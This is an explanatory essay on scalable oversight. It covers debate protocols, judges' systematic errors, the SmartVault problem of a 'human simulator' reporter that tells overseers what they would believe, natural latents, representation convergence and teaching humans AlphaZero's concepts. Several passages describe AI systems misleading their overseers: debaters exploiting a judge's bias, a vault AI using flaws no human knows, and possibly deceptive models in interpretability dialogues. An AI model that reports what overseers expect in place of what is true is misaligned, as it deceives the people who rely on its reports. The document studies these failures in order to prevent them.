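The requirement rules out a powerful way of exposing hidden errors. Some methods let a single untrusted prover convince a weak checker that a very long computation is correct by rewriting it as polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree 100 agree at no more than 100 points, so if Alice lies about one, checking it at a random point out of a million will expose her at least 99.99% of the time. This would defeat an obfuscated argument, because a falsehood hidden in one step would show up almost everywhere.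 But these methods require a formula for every step, and nobody has a formula for how a person decides whether something counts as a diamond. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Irving mentioned another obstacle. Rewriting a problem this way always creates plenty of independent evidence, but Alice also has to know the answers to the new claims.

For translation, this restriction applies only to claims about what the predictor's numbers mean. Claims about which numbers it computes can be checked exactly, because the predictor is a program. Brown-Cohen and colleagues similarly suggest using machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and prover-estimator debate for the rest. Whether a certain number means "diamond" would be left to debate.

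### Judges who make the same mistake every time

An oracle can also be wrong. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) uses a program M to represent the full procedure that a debate stands in for. M puts questions to a human judge H, and Irving asks what it would take for M(H), the procedure run with that judge, to be safe.

Irving's post distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. M can deal with random errors by asking more often. If eleven judges each have an independent 20% chance of misjudging a stone, the majority will be wrong only about 1% of the time. But if a certain kind of glass looks like diamond to everyone, all eleven judges will give the same wrong answer. M then has to reach a safe conclusion without relying too much on questions of that kind. A stable argument helps if the judge is wrong about a few of its leaf claims, but not if all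 of its leaf claims require her to recognize a diamond. Wei Dai, a researcher who read the post, asked how anyone would decide how much error to allow for.

Debaters have a reason to seek out such errors. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Charlie Steiner imagined judges who find claims with a positive tone more probable than claims with a negative one. Alice writes the subclaims, so she can phrase them to suit her case. If Bob gives the true probabilities, he loses when the judge rules. If he predicts the judge's biased answers, Alice can word her claims so that those answers contradict each other, and he loses the consistency checks. Irving called this "a big issue" and replied that a strong enough bias makes the full procedure unsafe before the rules of debate come into play, although some rules might tolerate some kinds of bias.

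Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) study human evaluators whose biases cause systematic errors in *Confirmation Bias*. They reanalysed earlier work in which simple oversight methods seemed to succeed, and found that the evaluators had probably benefited from knowing things the models didn't. That advantage shrinks as models improve, and the SmartVault's owner has already lost it. She is also predictably biased towards believing that whatever looks like a diamond is one. An Alice trained against this owner will learn to end every argument on a leaf claim about how the stone looks.

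## How far human and model concepts overlap

Debate is harder the further the predictor's concepts are from the owner's. If one of the predictor's variables tracks the diamond, Alice can point to it and run a few experiments in front of the judge. If nothing in the predictor corresponds so neatly to a diamond, she may need a long, fragile argument of a kind that often fails in prover-estimator debate even when it is honest. The evidence about the size of the gap between the two sets of concepts consists of thought experiments, a theorem about when concepts must translate, and comparisons between real networks.

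### Three kinds of mismatch

A model might think at a lower level than people do, using atoms as its basic concepts instead of solid objects. Christiano and colleagues find this scenario useful to consider but don't expect it to happen. If it did, they think it would be one of the easier cases, because scientists could trace how the new concepts make up the old ones. Each layer between quantum fields and diamonds would make the translation map longer, but the layers would also help the debaters. Alice could claim that certain fields make up carbon atoms and that those atoms form a crystal, and Bob could dispute either claim separately.

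A model might instead use higher-level concepts, such as ones about whole societies, and still accurately predict what each person says. A reporter trained on that model could easily become a human simulator that passes on those predictions.

The messy mismatches that worry Christiano and colleagues most have no such levels. A model might mix its beliefs about the world with its habits of reasoning, or work directly from correlations that capture real regularities but have no hierarchy. Alice would then struggle to break her argument into smaller claims. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues could recognize some of the structure inside large language models but make no sense of much of the rest. They also thought it plausible that models mostly use familiar concepts, but said they didn't know enough to be confident.

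### When a concept must translate

The natural abstraction hypothesis, the optimistic view, holds that many different kinds of minds will use roughly the same concepts if they learn from the same environment. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so babies must have mostly narrowed down the possible meanings before hearing it. The paper also cites the human-like concepts that researchers find inside neural networks. But Wentworth and Lorell want a guarantee that concepts will overlap, and they prove one for a simple case.

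Take two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, that the owner and the predictor both make predictions about. A latent variable M *mediates* between the parts if they are independent once we know its value:

P(X₁, X₂ | M) = P(X₁ | M) × P(X₂ | M).

A latent variable N is *redundant* if we can work out its value from either part, X₁ or X₂, alone, so that N = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. A natural latent meets both conditions. The temperature of a gas in a sealed container comes close to meeting them. We can work it out from any fair-sized portion of the gas, and once we know it, we can learn almost nothing more about the molecules in one corner from those in another.

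When there are many parts, a weaker form of redundancy requires only that we can recover the variable after leaving out any one part. For example, we can learn little about how a die is loaded from a single roll, but any 999 rolls out of 1,000 give nearly the same estimate. With two parts, the weak and strong forms are the same, because leaving out one part leaves only the other.

Now suppose that the owner's concept N is redundant, that the predictor's latent concepts M mediate between the parts, and that the owner and the predictor give the same probability to everything that could happen in the two parts. Then the value of M settles the value of N:

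1. Pick any value m of the predictor's concepts, and let p be the probability, given m, that N is "yes".
2. Each part reveals N, so the parts can never disagree about it. The probability that X₁ indicates "yes" while X₂ indicates "no" is therefore zero.
3. Given m, the parts are independent, so that same probability is p × (1 − p).
4. This is zero only if p is 0 or 1, so m leaves no doubt about N.

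Repeating this for every m gives a function g with N = g(M), which translates the predictor's concepts into the owner's. If the predictor and the owner both use natural latents, there is also a function in the other direction.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that the guarantee also requires redundancy. The predictor might use X₁ as its latent variable, since X₁ trivially mediates between itself and X₂, and the guarantee then holds only if the owner's concept is a function of X₁ alone. The predictor might instead use X₂, so the concept must also be a function of X₂ alone.

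### Two batches of a thousand flips

In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. She knows nothing about the coin at the start, so she considers every probability of heads from 0 to 1 equally likely. Suppose the predictor uses the concept of the coin's exact bias, while the owner only has the concept "mostly heads in the first batch".

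The bias mediates exactly, because once we know it, seeing one batch doesn't help us predict the other. The owner's concept is only approximately redundant, because the two batches have different majorities about 2% of the time, mostly when the coin is nearly fair. Someone who has seen only the second batch has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, compared with 1 bit for someone who has seen neither.

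The theorem tolerates such errors. If ε_med is the error in mediation and ε_red the error in redundancy, both in bits, then the uncertainty about the owner's concept that remains once we know the predictor's is at most

ε_med + 2ε_red = 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits.

A direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits. The map itself is simple: answer "mostly heads" if the bias is above one half.

Wentworth and Lorell's error bound gets worse as the number of parts grows, so they advise grouping the parts. For the die, they would compare the first 500 rolls with the last 500 instead of treating each roll as a separate part.

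### Applying the theorem to the vault

Let X₁ be the video and X₂ be what the police find in the morning. On an ordinary night, either one reveals whether the diamond is in the vault. But if a thief's screen fools the camera, the video shows a diamond and the police find a bare pedestal. "The diamond is in the vault" is then not redundant, so the theorem doesn't apply. If it were redundant, the owner could read the right answer off the video, so she wouldn't need a translation and a human simulator would be harmless.

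She could choose parts of the world that a screen can't affect, such as the thief's pack and the stock of a dealer in stolen gems. The concept might well be redundant across those. However, she and the predictor would have to make the same predictions about them, and they would probably disagree about exactly the plans she can't follow.

Agents whose predictions differ only slightly can have very different natural latents. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes a channel that carries a million bits. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, and another is almost certain that the output is random noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in a quadrillion, so 50 bits of evidence would be enough to change either agent's mind. The whole message is approximately a natural latent for the agent who trusts the channel, but the other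 agent's natural latent is empty because it sees nothing in common between input and output, so the two latents differ by a million bits. The vault's camera is a channel of this kind if the owner trusts it and the predictor has inferred that it shows a screen.

The post offers a partial fix, in which the agents construct their latents by resampling each part of the world given the others. In the channel example, they still disagree about which value their latent has, but they agree to within about 100 bits on what each value would imply about the message. The general version of this bound gets worse as the number of parts grows. Some commenters doubted that real cases look like the example, since the training data of different models, or of models and people, probably don't differ in this way. Another commenter thought a sudden change of concepts might be correct, because one decisive experiment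 can change how neuroscientists divide up the brain.

The theorem also doesn't limit the length of the map. If M stands for all of a network's activations, g could be a function of billions of numbers. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which latents. In a debate, Alice and Bob would have to do this.

Some concepts that people care about may not be redundant. Suppose the owner wants to keep the diamond her grandmother wore, and a thief swaps it for another of the same size and quality. Because the swap leaves few traces, a predictor could forecast the video, the stone's weight and its resale price without a variable for whose diamond it was. A map to the human concept might still exist, depending on which variables the predictor learned.

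In the comments on *The Plan 2025 Update*, a post about Wentworth's research, one reader accepts that natural abstractions exist but argues that concepts such as love and humour are exceptions because they depend on how a particular mind is built. Another thinks the work on natural latents covers only toy cases, and compares asking for the formula for good concepts to asking for the formula for a strong economy. This seems a fair criticism of the theory's scope, but it doesn't affect the proof, which is sound for the cases it covers.

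### Alien concepts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic researchers on AI risk, wrote that an AI system's thoughts are "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, guesses that this belief causes most of their disagreement, and works out what would follow if it were true.

Wentworth imagines an extreme case in which no faithful translation of human concepts fits inside an AI system, perhaps because it would be too long. People could not give such a system their values, or even reliable instructions, because their words would have no accurate counterpart in it. A system that aimed to keep "humans" alive would use its own version of the concept, and might replace people with something that met its definition but needed fewer resources. Interpretability tools would find only loose correlations that break down in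 new situations, and the problem would get worse as systems became more powerful. In that case, he would consider a 99% chance of doom reasonable. He puts the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about alien concepts at 10–20%.

If Wentworth's extreme case were real, there would be no correct map, so an honest Alice could not win by presenting one. She could only attack Bob's false maps.

Yudkowsky's reply was milder than the position Wentworth had described. He would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI system. He expects human and AI concepts to match less well when they concern what one can do with things, and least well when they are reflective, meaning that their boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. His example is "easy to understand". A system that never experiences effort might have seven categories for how well different methods work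 on a problem, none of which matches the human idea of easiness. Yudkowsky counts human values among the reflective concepts. He also suspects that more of the disagreement is about whether developers could reliably train a system to pursue an intended goal, even with a good map of its concepts.

On this view, the diamond is a fairly easy case. A commenter who used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, remembered him as the more optimistic of the two about translation, because carbon atoms in a diamond are a stable concept. The owner might have more trouble asking whether she would approve of a plan if she understood it.

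Wentworth replied a year and a half later, agreeing that an AI system would not use "easy to understand" as people do when they think about their own tasks. But he suggested that the concept "easy for a human to understand" might still be natural for any system that has to predict humans. Another commenter made a similar argument about values, saying that people's behavior is close enough to goal-directed that an efficient model of them would probably represent their goals explicitly. If so, a reflective concept might be translatable using the part of the model that describes people. A debater would then have to show that the reporter uses this part to find out what people mean rather than to predict what they will believe.

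Several readers asked why a very capable system wouldn't learn human concepts. Wentworth, arguing against his own view, imagined a system that models everything as quantum fields. It could pass an exam by predicting which marks the grader's pen will make, without using human concepts of the subject. Such a system would work much like a human simulator and would produce fluent text about diamonds, so fluency is poor evidence that a system's concepts overlap with ours.

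Another commenter argued that powerful systems will need different concepts because they need better predictions. Predictions made with human concepts have some error, and a system that must be much more accurate may have to replace those concepts. The chess program AlphaZero is a small example, since it has learned concepts that grandmasters lack. But better predictions don't always require new concepts. A jeweller can tell real diamonds from fakes more accurately with a microscope than with the naked eye, while still using the same two categories.

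### How similar are different networks?

Researchers have tried to measure the overlap directly. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks become more capable, their internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learns from images and another from text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis.

One test uses pairs of images and captions. A vision model processes the images and a language model processes the captions. For each image, the researchers list the ten other images whose activations are closest to its own, and do the same for its caption. The score is the average overlap between the two lists. A second measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities among all the items at once.

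Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that a network's size alone can raise these scores. The CKA score of two unrelated networks rises with the number of activations per layer, although with 1,024 pairs they would share only about 1% of their neighbours by chance, however wide their layers are. Depth also inflates scores, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which for two 30-layer networks is the highest of 900 scores.

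To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the images, and found the best score again. They repeated this many times and set a threshold τ that shuffled data would exceed at most about 5% of the time. If s is the real score and 1 the highest possible, the corrected score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if s is below τ. For example, a raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

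Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It lowered the correlation between a pair's CKA score and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between shared neighbours and ability stayed near 0.85. More capable language models matched vision models better on which items were close together, but not on how close they were. The researchers therefore proposed a narrower "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared neighbourhoods.

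Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting the best score over many layers can make the CKA trend disappear, so wider convergence is still an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in the range over which they compare it. The CKA trend might disappear because distances differ between networks, even if the relations between distant items match.

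Some of the similarity may have little to do with learning about the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Networks with random weights had an average similarity score (CKA) of 0.864, higher than the 0.612 of trained ones. Among trained models, the similarity was concentrated in the layers that process the input, and was strongest on hard problems where the models' reasoning failed. The paper concludes that the models process text in a shared way but do not share a way of turning it into decisions. This is a problem for a debater who wants to explain a forecast, because the important concepts may be in the layers that differ most.

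*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), by contrast, calls the evidence that representations converge "already overwhelming", both between models and with the human brain, though it finds no consensus about what they converge to.

Comparisons with people matter more for translation than comparisons between models, since two models could share concepts that no person has. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review of work that compares language models with brain data, derives three predictions from the Platonic hypothesis. If brains share the common representation, models should match brain data better when they are larger, when they are trained on a wider range of tasks, and when they handle images as well as text. Such matches are difficult to interpret, however, because the choice of measure can change which models seem most like the brain, as Gröger and colleagues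 note.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the more basic objection that a high similarity score can come from a chance correlation rather than a shared representation. It connects this to the disjunction problem in philosophy, the difficulty of telling whether an internal state stands for "diamond" or for "diamond or good fake". The paper suggests looking at how a representation functions in the whole system, as Bob did with the scale.

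Shared neighbourhoods would still help a debate. If the owner and the predictor group stones in the same way, Alice can explain a pattern by showing the judge the scenes closest to it, although several maps might fit those scenes equally well. But on camera, a good fake's nearest neighbours are real diamonds. The owner and the predictor could classify all of those neighbours in the same way while other activations in the predictor encode that the fake is glass.

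## Teaching the judge a concept that humans lack

If the predictor uses a concept that the owner lacks, the debaters could try to teach it to her before they ask for a ruling. She could then label scenes she used to misjudge, and developers could train the reporter on her labels. A human simulator that copies what she used to believe would get some of these labels wrong, so training would favour the direct translator.

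Christiano and colleagues examine this hope theoretically. They propose a way to get better labels, look for a conceivable case in which a bad reporter would still match every label, and then change the proposal to handle that case. At one point they assume that debate works perfectly and still conclude that it would not be enough.

### Labels from the person who made the plan

Suppose a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the observers, and then writes the labels herself. The camera has 100 software vulnerabilities that a person could think of, and she exploits number 9. An observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. A reporter that imitates this observer gives an answer that contradicts her label.

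But a reporter could imitate a better observer who checks all 100 vulnerabilities. The reporter would match the operator's labels, because she can only use ideas that people have. It would fail later, when the vault's AI system exploits something no person knows about, such as an effect in transistors that corrupts the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless. Somebody would have to learn the physics before anyone could label that scene correctly.

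### Assistants trained by debate

AI assistants could teach humans the concept they lack. Debate and related methods might train assistants to suggest hypotheses, run experiments and explain the results honestly. Christiano and colleagues call this "doing science", by which they mean any of the normal ways people improve their picture of the world. Once the operator understands the transistors, she can plan an attack that uses them and label it correctly, while the reporter limited to the 100 familiar vulnerabilities mislabels it.

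Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that debate itself has no problems, so their assistants are as honest and helpful as their abilities allow. The remaining problem is how much computation the assistants need. The predictor got its knowledge from gradient descent, which trains a network by repeatedly adjusting its numbers to reduce its error. Gradient descent can use any adjustment that improves the forecasts, whether or not anyone could understand it. The assistants have to find the same knowledge and also put it into a form that people can follow, which could take far more computation. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. Training the second might take much more computation.

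If the budget runs out before the assistants have explained everything, a reporter can imitate a person who has learned as much as the budget allowed. Its answers match every label because such a person wrote the labels. When the vault's system later uses knowledge that nobody explained, this reporter answers that the diamond is safe.

A better-taught judge can label more scenes. But as long as the predictor has relevant information that she lacks, her labels still cannot distinguish the direct translator from a simulator of the better-taught judge.

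### Searching for the best notes

Imitative generalization tries to remove the limit by searching directly for knowledge that people can use. According to *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, an introduction to the method, overseers need access to everything their models know.

One can think of the knowledge as a set of notes, z, that a person reads before making predictions. A model learns to imitate the predictions a person would make after reading any given notes. A search then looks for the notes with the highest score,

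log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z),

where P(z) is how plausible people find the notes, and P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z) is the probability that a person who has read them gives to what actually happened in case i.

Suppose the camera flickered on 20 nights, and on 15 of those nights the guards later found a door unlocked. Someone without notes gives an unlocked door a 50% chance each night. Someone with a note that the chance is 75% after a flicker gives the actual record a probability about 14 times higher. The search therefore adopts this note unless people find it less than about 1/14 as plausible as having no note. A note that only sounds convincing gains nothing from the second term, which increases only if people predict better with the note. An explanation that a model attaches to its own forecast isn't tested this way, because the model may have made the forecast without using it.

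If the search works, developers get the most useful notes they can find within their budget, even if no assistant could have discovered them by doing science. Christiano and colleagues consider this more speculative than debate, but they again assume it succeeds.

Christiano and colleagues object that the notes are scored on how well they predict observations. The owner wants notes that explain transistors and leave her ideas of "diamond" and "robber" as they were. But the notes that predict best might replace her whole picture of the world, and the score doesn't require the new picture to include diamonds. After reading them, she might be able to say exactly what the camera will show at noon but have no idea whether the diamond is in the room. She would have the predictor's concepts and would still need to translate them into her own. This could happen with any of the mismatches that Christiano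 and colleagues describe, and they then turn to training penalties that might favour the direct translator without better labels.

### What the argument assumes

The conclusion rests on two demanding requirements. A method must work for every predictor that training could plausibly produce, so a single failure is enough to reject it. Training with the method must also take only a little more computation than training the same system without it. Christiano and colleagues want methods that work in the worst case because they fear that a method that works for human-level systems could fail soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to find a replacement.

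If we drop the worst-case requirement, we have an argument that debate could fail but no estimate of how often it would. If assistants could explain most of what the predictor knows, debate might supply correct labels for nearly every plan. The owner also needs only the knowledge that matters for the plan in front of her, and one effect in transistors might take an afternoon to explain. But the vault's system searches for plans that look good to her, so it is likely to find plans that depend on things she hasn't learned yet.

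Without the limit on computation, the argument from cost would be much weaker. Developers could keep the assistants working until people understood everything relevant. People would build on their old concepts, so they would probably keep the concept "diamond" and not need imitative generalization. In practice, the relative cost matters a lot. Many developers might pay twice as much for a system whose knowledge they could understand, but few would pay a thousand times as much, and a competitor could sell a cheaper vault.

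### Thirteen concepts from AlphaZero

Chess offers some direct evidence about whether people can learn a machine's concepts. The program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero's network and tried to teach them to four grandmasters who had each held a world championship title.

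They represented a concept as a direction v in the network's activations. AlphaZero considers many sequences of moves before choosing one. Let z⁺ be the activations along the sequence it chose and z⁻ the activations along a worse one. The researchers looked for the v that solves

minimize ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t,

where ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute sizes of v's entries, so that v uses as few activations as possible. The result is a pattern that is at least as strong at each step of the chosen plan as in the rejected one.

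The researchers tested whether each of these patterns could be taught to a student, an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version on less than a fifth of the pattern's positions. This test removed 97.6% of the patterns. Another filter kept only those that fitted AlphaZero's own games better than human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest. About 17 patterns in every 1,000 passed both.

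Each grandmaster then tried to solve puzzles for three or four concepts, usually four puzzles per concept. Next, they saw the same puzzles with the continuations AlphaZero had calculated. Finally, they tried new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
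|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but if each concept counts as one observation, the results imply a standard error of at least 0.32. Even then, a gain of 0.85 would be unlikely to come from luck alone.

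The cause of the gain is less clear. The researchers compared their student networks with students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but the grandmasters had no comparison group. Schut and colleagues say that seeing AlphaZero's solutions may simply have encouraged the grandmasters to look for stranger moves, though they add that players at this level already look for moves that are not obvious. They call the study a proof of concept.

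One concept involved small moves that prepare a surprising sacrifice. In one puzzle, a grandmaster put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then brought the bishop back. The pawn's advance weakened the black king enough for White to give up a queen later and still have the better position. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before being taught it and two of four afterwards.

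### When a new concept contradicts an old one

The study's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), describes in more detail a failure to teach the concept of playing for space even with less material. Before the teaching, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the puzzles. Afterwards, on a new position, the same player rejected AlphaZero's pawn move because Black had a reply that tried to hold on to extra material. In AlphaZero's calculations, the rook that made this reply was badly placed. The concept also went against the rule to bring the king to safety early.

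After the teaching, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but then played a different one. The researchers suspect that they fell back on familiar strategies. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) concludes from the study that experts could understand the new concepts but had trouble learning those that conflicted heavily with accepted ideas of good play. Similarly, the vault's owner might follow an explanation of why a perfect-looking diamond is probably fake, but still rule that the next one she sees is real.

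The results are mildly encouraging for Christiano and colleagues' argument. People learned something from a network that nobody had designed to be understood. Teaching a concept could also take much less training than discovering it. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, a student network reached a level that took AlphaZero between 10,000 and 250,000 training iterations of self-play. However, the student had nearly the same design as its teacher, and the concepts had already passed a test of whether they were teachable. Such a test would exclude the knowledge that Christiano and colleagues' argument treats as hard to teach.

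We can also learn little from chess about the danger of losing the concept "diamond". AlphaZero and the grandmasters use the same board, pieces and rules, including the same definition of a win. A new concept can change how a player judges a position without making it unclear whether the king is in checkmate.

### New words for a model's concepts

Schut and colleagues had no names for the concepts they taught, and they warn that their descriptions may be incomplete. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people should invent words for such concepts. They accept that a long description in ordinary words might be possible, but nobody would want to repeat it at every mention, just as nobody would want to describe a house instead of saying "house". A short word also combines easily with others, as "house" does in "houseboat".

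Their other reason, which matters more in a debate, is that a familiar word can make people assume the model's concept matches the human one. Researchers at OpenAI found a "sentiment neuron", a single activation that tracked how positive a text was. That name encourages people to assume the network has the human concept of sentiment, while a new word such as "sentiment-M" reminds them that its concept may differ. In the same way, if Alice labels one of the predictor's patterns "diamond", she assumes the answer to the question Bob wants to raise, whereas if she calls it "zib", she still has to show what it means.

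To give a language model a new word, developers add it to the vocabulary and train only the word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model. Hewitt and his coauthors used this method to try to capture the open model Gemma's standard for a good answer. They had Gemma score several of its own answers to each question, then trained a word on the contrast between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. When they asked Gemma for answers that were "extremely" good in this sense, its scores averaged 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not" good ones. The higher-scoring answers seemed effusive, with rich language. The researchers did not measure whether a person could use the word to predict Gemma's scores.

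Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained words for seven simple concepts, such as flattery, wrong answers and single-sentence answers. They measured each word by

share of the gap closed = (score with the word − usual score) / (score of the training examples − usual score).

On average, the words closed 92% of the gap. The researchers also asked the model what each word meant, had a stronger model summarize the replies, and replaced the word in the prompt with that summary. These descriptions closed 83% of the gap, even though nobody had trained the model to describe the words. The model's best single synonym closed only 39%.

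A description can pass this test and still mislead a human reader. Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for the word that meant single-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request to Gemini, a different model, cut the median reply from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. If a model stood in for the human judge, it might understand "lack" as the debaters meant it, while a person reading the transcript would not.

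The description of the word for wrong answers had a different flaw. It closed 127% of the gap, but it included instructions to answer with a random word or a string of characters. Someone who relied on it would not expect a fluent answer with a mistake in it.

These seven concepts were human ones, so the experiments mostly show people teaching a machine. A harder concept was "likely", meaning an answer that Gemini gives a higher probability than a reference answer. Nobody can easily write a rule for this. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with a trained word, compared with 28% when it was given five examples in the prompt.

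Later work suggests that a new word is most reliable when it points to something the model already represents. *Concept Tokens* (2026) trained one word for the Eiffel Tower and another for an invented tower in Montevideo. The first clearly captured its subject. The second conveyed a famous tower in Uruguay, but the model was inconsistent about whether the city was Montevideo or Buenos Aires, and it tended to make up details. A new word may therefore work well for naming one of the predictor's own patterns, but less well for teaching the predictor a human concept it lacks.

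A model asked to define a new word may also invent others, as one occasionally did in Park, Ramamurthi and Terry's *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025). Hewitt and colleagues' models could read their new words but not write them, so a debater could not have used one in an argument. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) also trains the numbers a model needs to output a new word, using several kinds of question instead of only requests for a certain kind of answer.

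### A model that teaches its user

A fixed set of puzzles cannot respond to a student's mistakes. Schut and colleagues suggest that future students could play their own moves against AlphaZero and see how it answers. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes agentic interpretability, in which a model talks with a user, tracks what the user understands, and uses this to help the user understand the model. In one imagined example, a chess model notices that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions. It introduces a concept under a new name and sets puzzles aimed at that difficulty.

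They also propose a way to test the student. Let f(x) be the value of the model's concept for case x, such as whether a certain neuron is active. The student predicts f(x) for new cases, and the researchers compare her predictions with the true values. If nobody can read f directly, they have to use an indirect measure, such as whether the player's chess rating improves.

The method depends on a cooperative teacher. Kim and colleagues say that other methods may be better for high-stakes uses where a model might be deceptive, because a conversation can miss important behaviour. They suggest questioning a model while changing its activations, which would make it harder for the model to keep a false story consistent. Even an honest teacher may be wrong, since models often can't accurately explain their own behaviour. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that the resulting interpretation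 depends on how the conversation went, so it will be hard for other researchers to reproduce.

### What an opponent would add

A debate would give the student a second teacher who gains by finding her misunderstandings. Suppose Alice teaches the owner the word "zib" for a pattern in the predictor's activations. After 50 examples, the owner thinks that zib means "a theft is about to happen". Bob looks for a scene where her idea doesn't match the pattern, and finds one in which a guard is about to take the diamond to a jeweller. She predicts no zib, but the developers read the activations and find that the pattern is strong. Zib seems to mean something closer to "the diamond is about to leave".

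Random tests often miss such cases. If her version of the concept differs from the predictor's in 1% of scenes, a test of 100 random scenes has a 37% chance of containing no disagreement. Bob, however, can search thousands of scenes and show her only the most revealing one. Alice then has a reason to teach the concept accurately from the start, because any gap gives Bob a chance to win. Bob could also catch machine-only synonyms by asking the owner, rather than another model, what she would expect from "a lack answer".

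Nobody seems to have tested this. The grandmasters learned from examples alone, the experiments with new words had no human students, and Kim and colleagues' examples are hypothetical. Chess would be a good place to test it. One group of strong players could study AlphaZero's solutions, as the grandmasters did. A second group could spend the same total time studying fewer solutions, along with positions that an opponent chose because a natural misreading of the concept leads to the wrong move. A third group could study strong but unrelated moves, to measure the effect of priming. Researchers could then compare all three groups on new puzzles.

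### Using a concept and checking it

A student who passed every such test would have shown only that she could use the concept she was taught. Checking that it was the right concept is a different skill, and sometimes an easier one. Schut and colleagues could mark the grandmasters' answers against AlphaZero's moves without being able to find those moves themselves. But they could not catch AlphaZero's own mistakes this way, because if it had misjudged a position, a grandmaster who learned to make the same mistake would have scored a point. Chess players can look for such mistakes by playing the position out and seeing who wins.

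The owner can check part of what she learned about zib in a similar way. Bob can use readings of the predictor's activations to correct her until she predicts the pattern almost perfectly. But she will not learn from more of this practice whether zib tracks the diamond or only what people will believe about the diamond.

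## What experiments with weaker judges have measured

The SmartVault's owner struggles with zib because she lacks a concept, but most experiments with weaker judges have studied other disadvantages. In some, the debaters have read a text that the judge can't see. In others, everyone sees the same material, but the judge reasons less well or knows less about the subject. These experiments show when debate helps judges with those disadvantages, but they provide much less evidence about when it helps a judge who lacks a concept.

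### A weaker model checks a stronger one

Elasky and colleagues had a strong model solve a problem. A second copy of the model, the critic, said whether it agreed with the solution, and the two copies argued for two rounds. A weaker model, the judge, then decided whether the solution was correct. The comparison condition, open consultancy, had no critic. The judge always saw the whole problem and the solution, so its only disadvantage relative to the debaters was weaker reasoning.

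The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver works out a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one. The researchers scored the judge separately on recognizing correct solutions and recognizing incorrect ones, then averaged the two scores, so a judge who approved everything would do badly.

| Task | Debater (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Change in judge's score with debate | Judge checks for itself, without critic | With critic |
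|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (74%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (68%) | gpt-oss-20B (59%) | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65%) | Qwen3-4B (52%) | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (63%) | Gemini 3 Flash (13%) | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 (61%) | Opus 4.5 (29%) | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |

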